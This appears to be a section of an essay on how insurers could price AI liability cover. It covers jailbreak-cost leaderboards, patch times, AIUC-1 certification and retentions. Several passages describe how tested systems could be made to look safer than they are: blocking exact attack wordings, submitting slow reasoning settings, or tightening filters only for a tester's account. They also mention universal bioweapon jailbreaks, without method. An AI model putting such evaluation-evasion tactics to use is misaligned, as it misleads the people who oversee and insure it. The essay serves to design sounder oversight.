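An insurer also must find out which providers have strong safeguards. It needs a rating factor, a fact about the client that changes the premium, as a driver's age does in car insurance. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* contrasts AI test scores with the weather-station readings that trigger payouts under some other policies. Anyone can verify a weather reading, but an AI system's score changes with the test, the tester, the model version and how a business uses the system. Underwriters also need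 evidence that a better score leads to fewer or smaller claims.

FAR.AI's cost to jailbreak, which differed more than a hundredfold between models, is the most obvious measure to base premiums on. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. An insurer could reasonably use it to rank providers, but could not assume that a model that costs 200 times as much to jailbreak will produce a two-hundredth of the claims.

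The ranking seems fairly solid, since Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. On the two weaker models, the expert's attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so an insurer could run the cheap random search and still learn roughly which fields an expert could attack most successfully. But the test can't separate the two strongest models, because it broke neither. A premium based on it would give both providers a reason to keep passing the test but no reason to strengthen their safeguards further.

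These scores go out of date within weeks. FAR.AI tested four providers' flagship models in the week of 29 June, and by the week of 13 July three of the four had newer models. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. By mid-July, an annual premium based on the June result would have been too high judged by the expert's attacks and too low judged by the random ones.

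A provider that knew an insurer's test could also raise its score by blocking the exact wording of the attacks, without becoming much safer. FAR.AI withholds some attacks, which helps. It also sensibly gave AI companies an unredacted report before publication so they could improve their security, but retesting those companies with the same attacks would make them look safer than they were.

Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so a provider could submit its slowest and most expensive setting for testing while most customers use a cheaper one. A provider that recognised the tester's account could also tighten the filters for that account alone. An insurer should therefore open ordinary accounts, vary the settings, and test without warning.

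Some models are closed to outside testers. Gallagher Re treats restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos as a new category of model, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Gallagher Re's Pocock said in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock expects insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty. But a restricted release keeps most criminals away from the model, so the surcharge could penalise one of the more careful ways to release a model.

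### Time to patch

An insurer could instead base premiums on how quickly a provider blocks a jailbreak after someone reports it. This stays useful for longer than an attack score because it reflects how the provider works, whichever model it is selling. Rosanes described six weeks of silence from Moonshot, which would still worry an insurer after the company's next release. But a provider with strong safeguards may receive only one or two serious reports a year, too few to distinguish good habits from luck.

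A provider could understate how long it takes to fix a jailbreak by counting from when it confirms a report instead of when it receives it, or by blocking only the reported wording and declaring the jailbreak fixed. An insurer can guard against both by taking the start time from the person who sent the report and retesting with reworded versions of the jailbreak.

It is harder to stop a provider from choosing not to learn about jailbreaks. A company that closed its reporting programme and stopped looking for jailbreaks would have no slow repairs on its record. The insurer could have its own testers report jailbreaks without saying who they work for. It would then get a response time for every provider, including those that discourage reports.

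### Audits and certificates

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has more than 50 controls. An auditor examines the vendor once a year, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter. According to LRQA, which offers services around the standard, each quarter's tests include thousands of simulated attacks and cover risks including jailbreaks. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, whereas Trout and colleagues expect ISO 42001, a broader standard for managing AI, to be revised about every five years.

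The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Even those could be out of date if the vendor has since switched the agent to a different provider's model.

Zeltser also explains how a vendor could get a certificate without deserving much confidence. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data the audit includes. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Documents alone can satisfy some controls that depend on judgement.

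He worries most about AIUC itself, because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares it to the credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies.

The answer depends on who pays the claims. The marketing firm Pedowitz Group describes AIUC as assessing the risk while insurers at Lloyd's back the policies with their own money. If so, AIUC could lose its reputation and future business over a lenient certificate, but the insurers would bear most of the immediate loss. Fortune (2025) reported that one of AIUC's backers is a co-founder of Anthropic, which could create a conflict of interest if AIUC had to grade Anthropic's models.

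AIUC-1 currently has no controls for the providers of the underlying models, as Trout and colleagues point out, so it can help insurers price a deployer's policy but not a provider's. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closer to grading providers, because it requires them to withstand common jailbreaks using defences that their competitors already run. Since this is a minimum, it would work better as a condition of cover than as a reason for a discount.

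Other proposals rely more on paperwork. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, recommends that insurers tie cover and premiums to established risk-management frameworks, as cyber insurers do with security controls. Good records may help an insurer identify careless deployers, but a provider can also keep thorough records of a weak filter.

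### Who prices on these tests now

No insurer appears to base a provider's premium on how well its models resist jailbreaks. The nearest case is ElevenLabs, an AI voice company whose AIUC-1 certification helped it get insurance for its voice agents. The certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the agents do when customers deploy them. The companies involved don't seem to have published how much a better test result would have lowered the premium.

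Insurers at Lloyd's use AIUC's assessments to set terms, according to Pedowitz Group. Because nobody has claims data yet, AIUC simulates an agent's failures and uses them to estimate how large losses might be. Insurance Thought Leadership objects that when AIUC or Armilla both tests and insures a system, the results are no longer independent. An insurer that pays the claims has good reason to test strictly, so the lack of independence matters less when it sets its own prices than when a reinsurer or competitor wants to rely on its results.

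Older insurance markets suggest how large discounts might be if insurers start to offer them. Trout and colleagues report that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40 percent depending on what safety engineers found, and that cyber insurers offer up to 25 percent off for excellent security. On a $5.9 million premium, those percentages would come to as much as $2.4 million and $1.5 million a year.

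### Making the incentive stronger

A higher retention rewards stronger safeguards even if the insurer can't measure them. If each provider bore the first $100 million of a claim, becoming immune would save it an average of $2 million a year in its own losses. The retention would raise its total saving from $5.9 million to $6.7 million under equal premiums and fully shared losses, but reduce it from $59 million to $49 million under marginal premiums, because a provider's retention is the same whether or not its competitors fail at the same time. High retentions are therefore useful when the insurer can't tell its clients apart, but accurate premiums work better when it can.

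A fixed retention also gives the provider no reason to limit the damage once a claim has passed that amount. Coinsurance gives it a reason, because the provider pays a set share of the whole loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers may need coinsurance for claims over a model's outputs, where the cause is often hard to verify.

Repricing during the year would keep the premium closer to the current risk. Trout and colleagues propose giving clients time to fix any problems found in each retest. A client that fixes them keeps its terms, and one that doesn't may pay more or be refused renewal.

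The best time to reprice a provider's policy is before a major release. Suppose a provider that had been immune plans to launch a weaker model halfway through the year. Under an annual policy with marginal pricing, it would pay nothing more until renewal, although the launch would raise the insurer's costs by $59 million a year. If the insurer quoted a charge of $29.5 million for the remaining six months, the provider would see the cost while it could still delay the launch. The insurer should base such charges on its own tests, because providers would voluntarily report fewer jailbreaks if doing so could raise their premiums.

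Insurers would find it easier to adjust premiums for deployers, because a deployer's provider can see much of what an insurer needs to know. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get data from providers on whether a customer has switched off the content filter, which model it uses, and how often the provider blocks its requests. An insurer could then warn a software firm the same week it disabled its filter, instead of finding out from a claim.

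A discount for sharing fixes would correct the main defect of marginal pricing. When the immune provider gives its fix to the other nine, the insurer's costs fall by a further $531 million a year. If the insurer paid the immune provider a tenth of that, the provider would receive $53 million, nearly as much as it saves by being immune. The insurer could afford the payment because it would collect premiums set for the old risk until the next renewal. To avoid paying for trivial fixes, it could test how many other providers' models the jailbreak worked on before and after they adopted the fix.

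This only works for an insurer that covers most of the providers. If ten insurers each covered one provider, the insurer whose provider shared would gain nothing from the other nine being safer, and the other nine insurers would each prefer that someone else pay the reward. An industry mutual that covered all the providers would avoid this problem.

Insurers could also pay for the research themselves, as they did with electricity. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to study the fires that electrical equipment was causing. Building codes later incorporated its standards. In 1995, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It published a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000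 in 2019, though other improvements in wiring presumably helped.

Research on jailbreaks would be put to use faster than research on fires, because a provider can add a new filter to every copy of a model it runs within a day, whereas electricians had to install new circuit breakers one house at a time. But attackers, unlike electrical fires, adapt to safeguards, so an insurer that paid for a better filter would have to keep paying for improvements.
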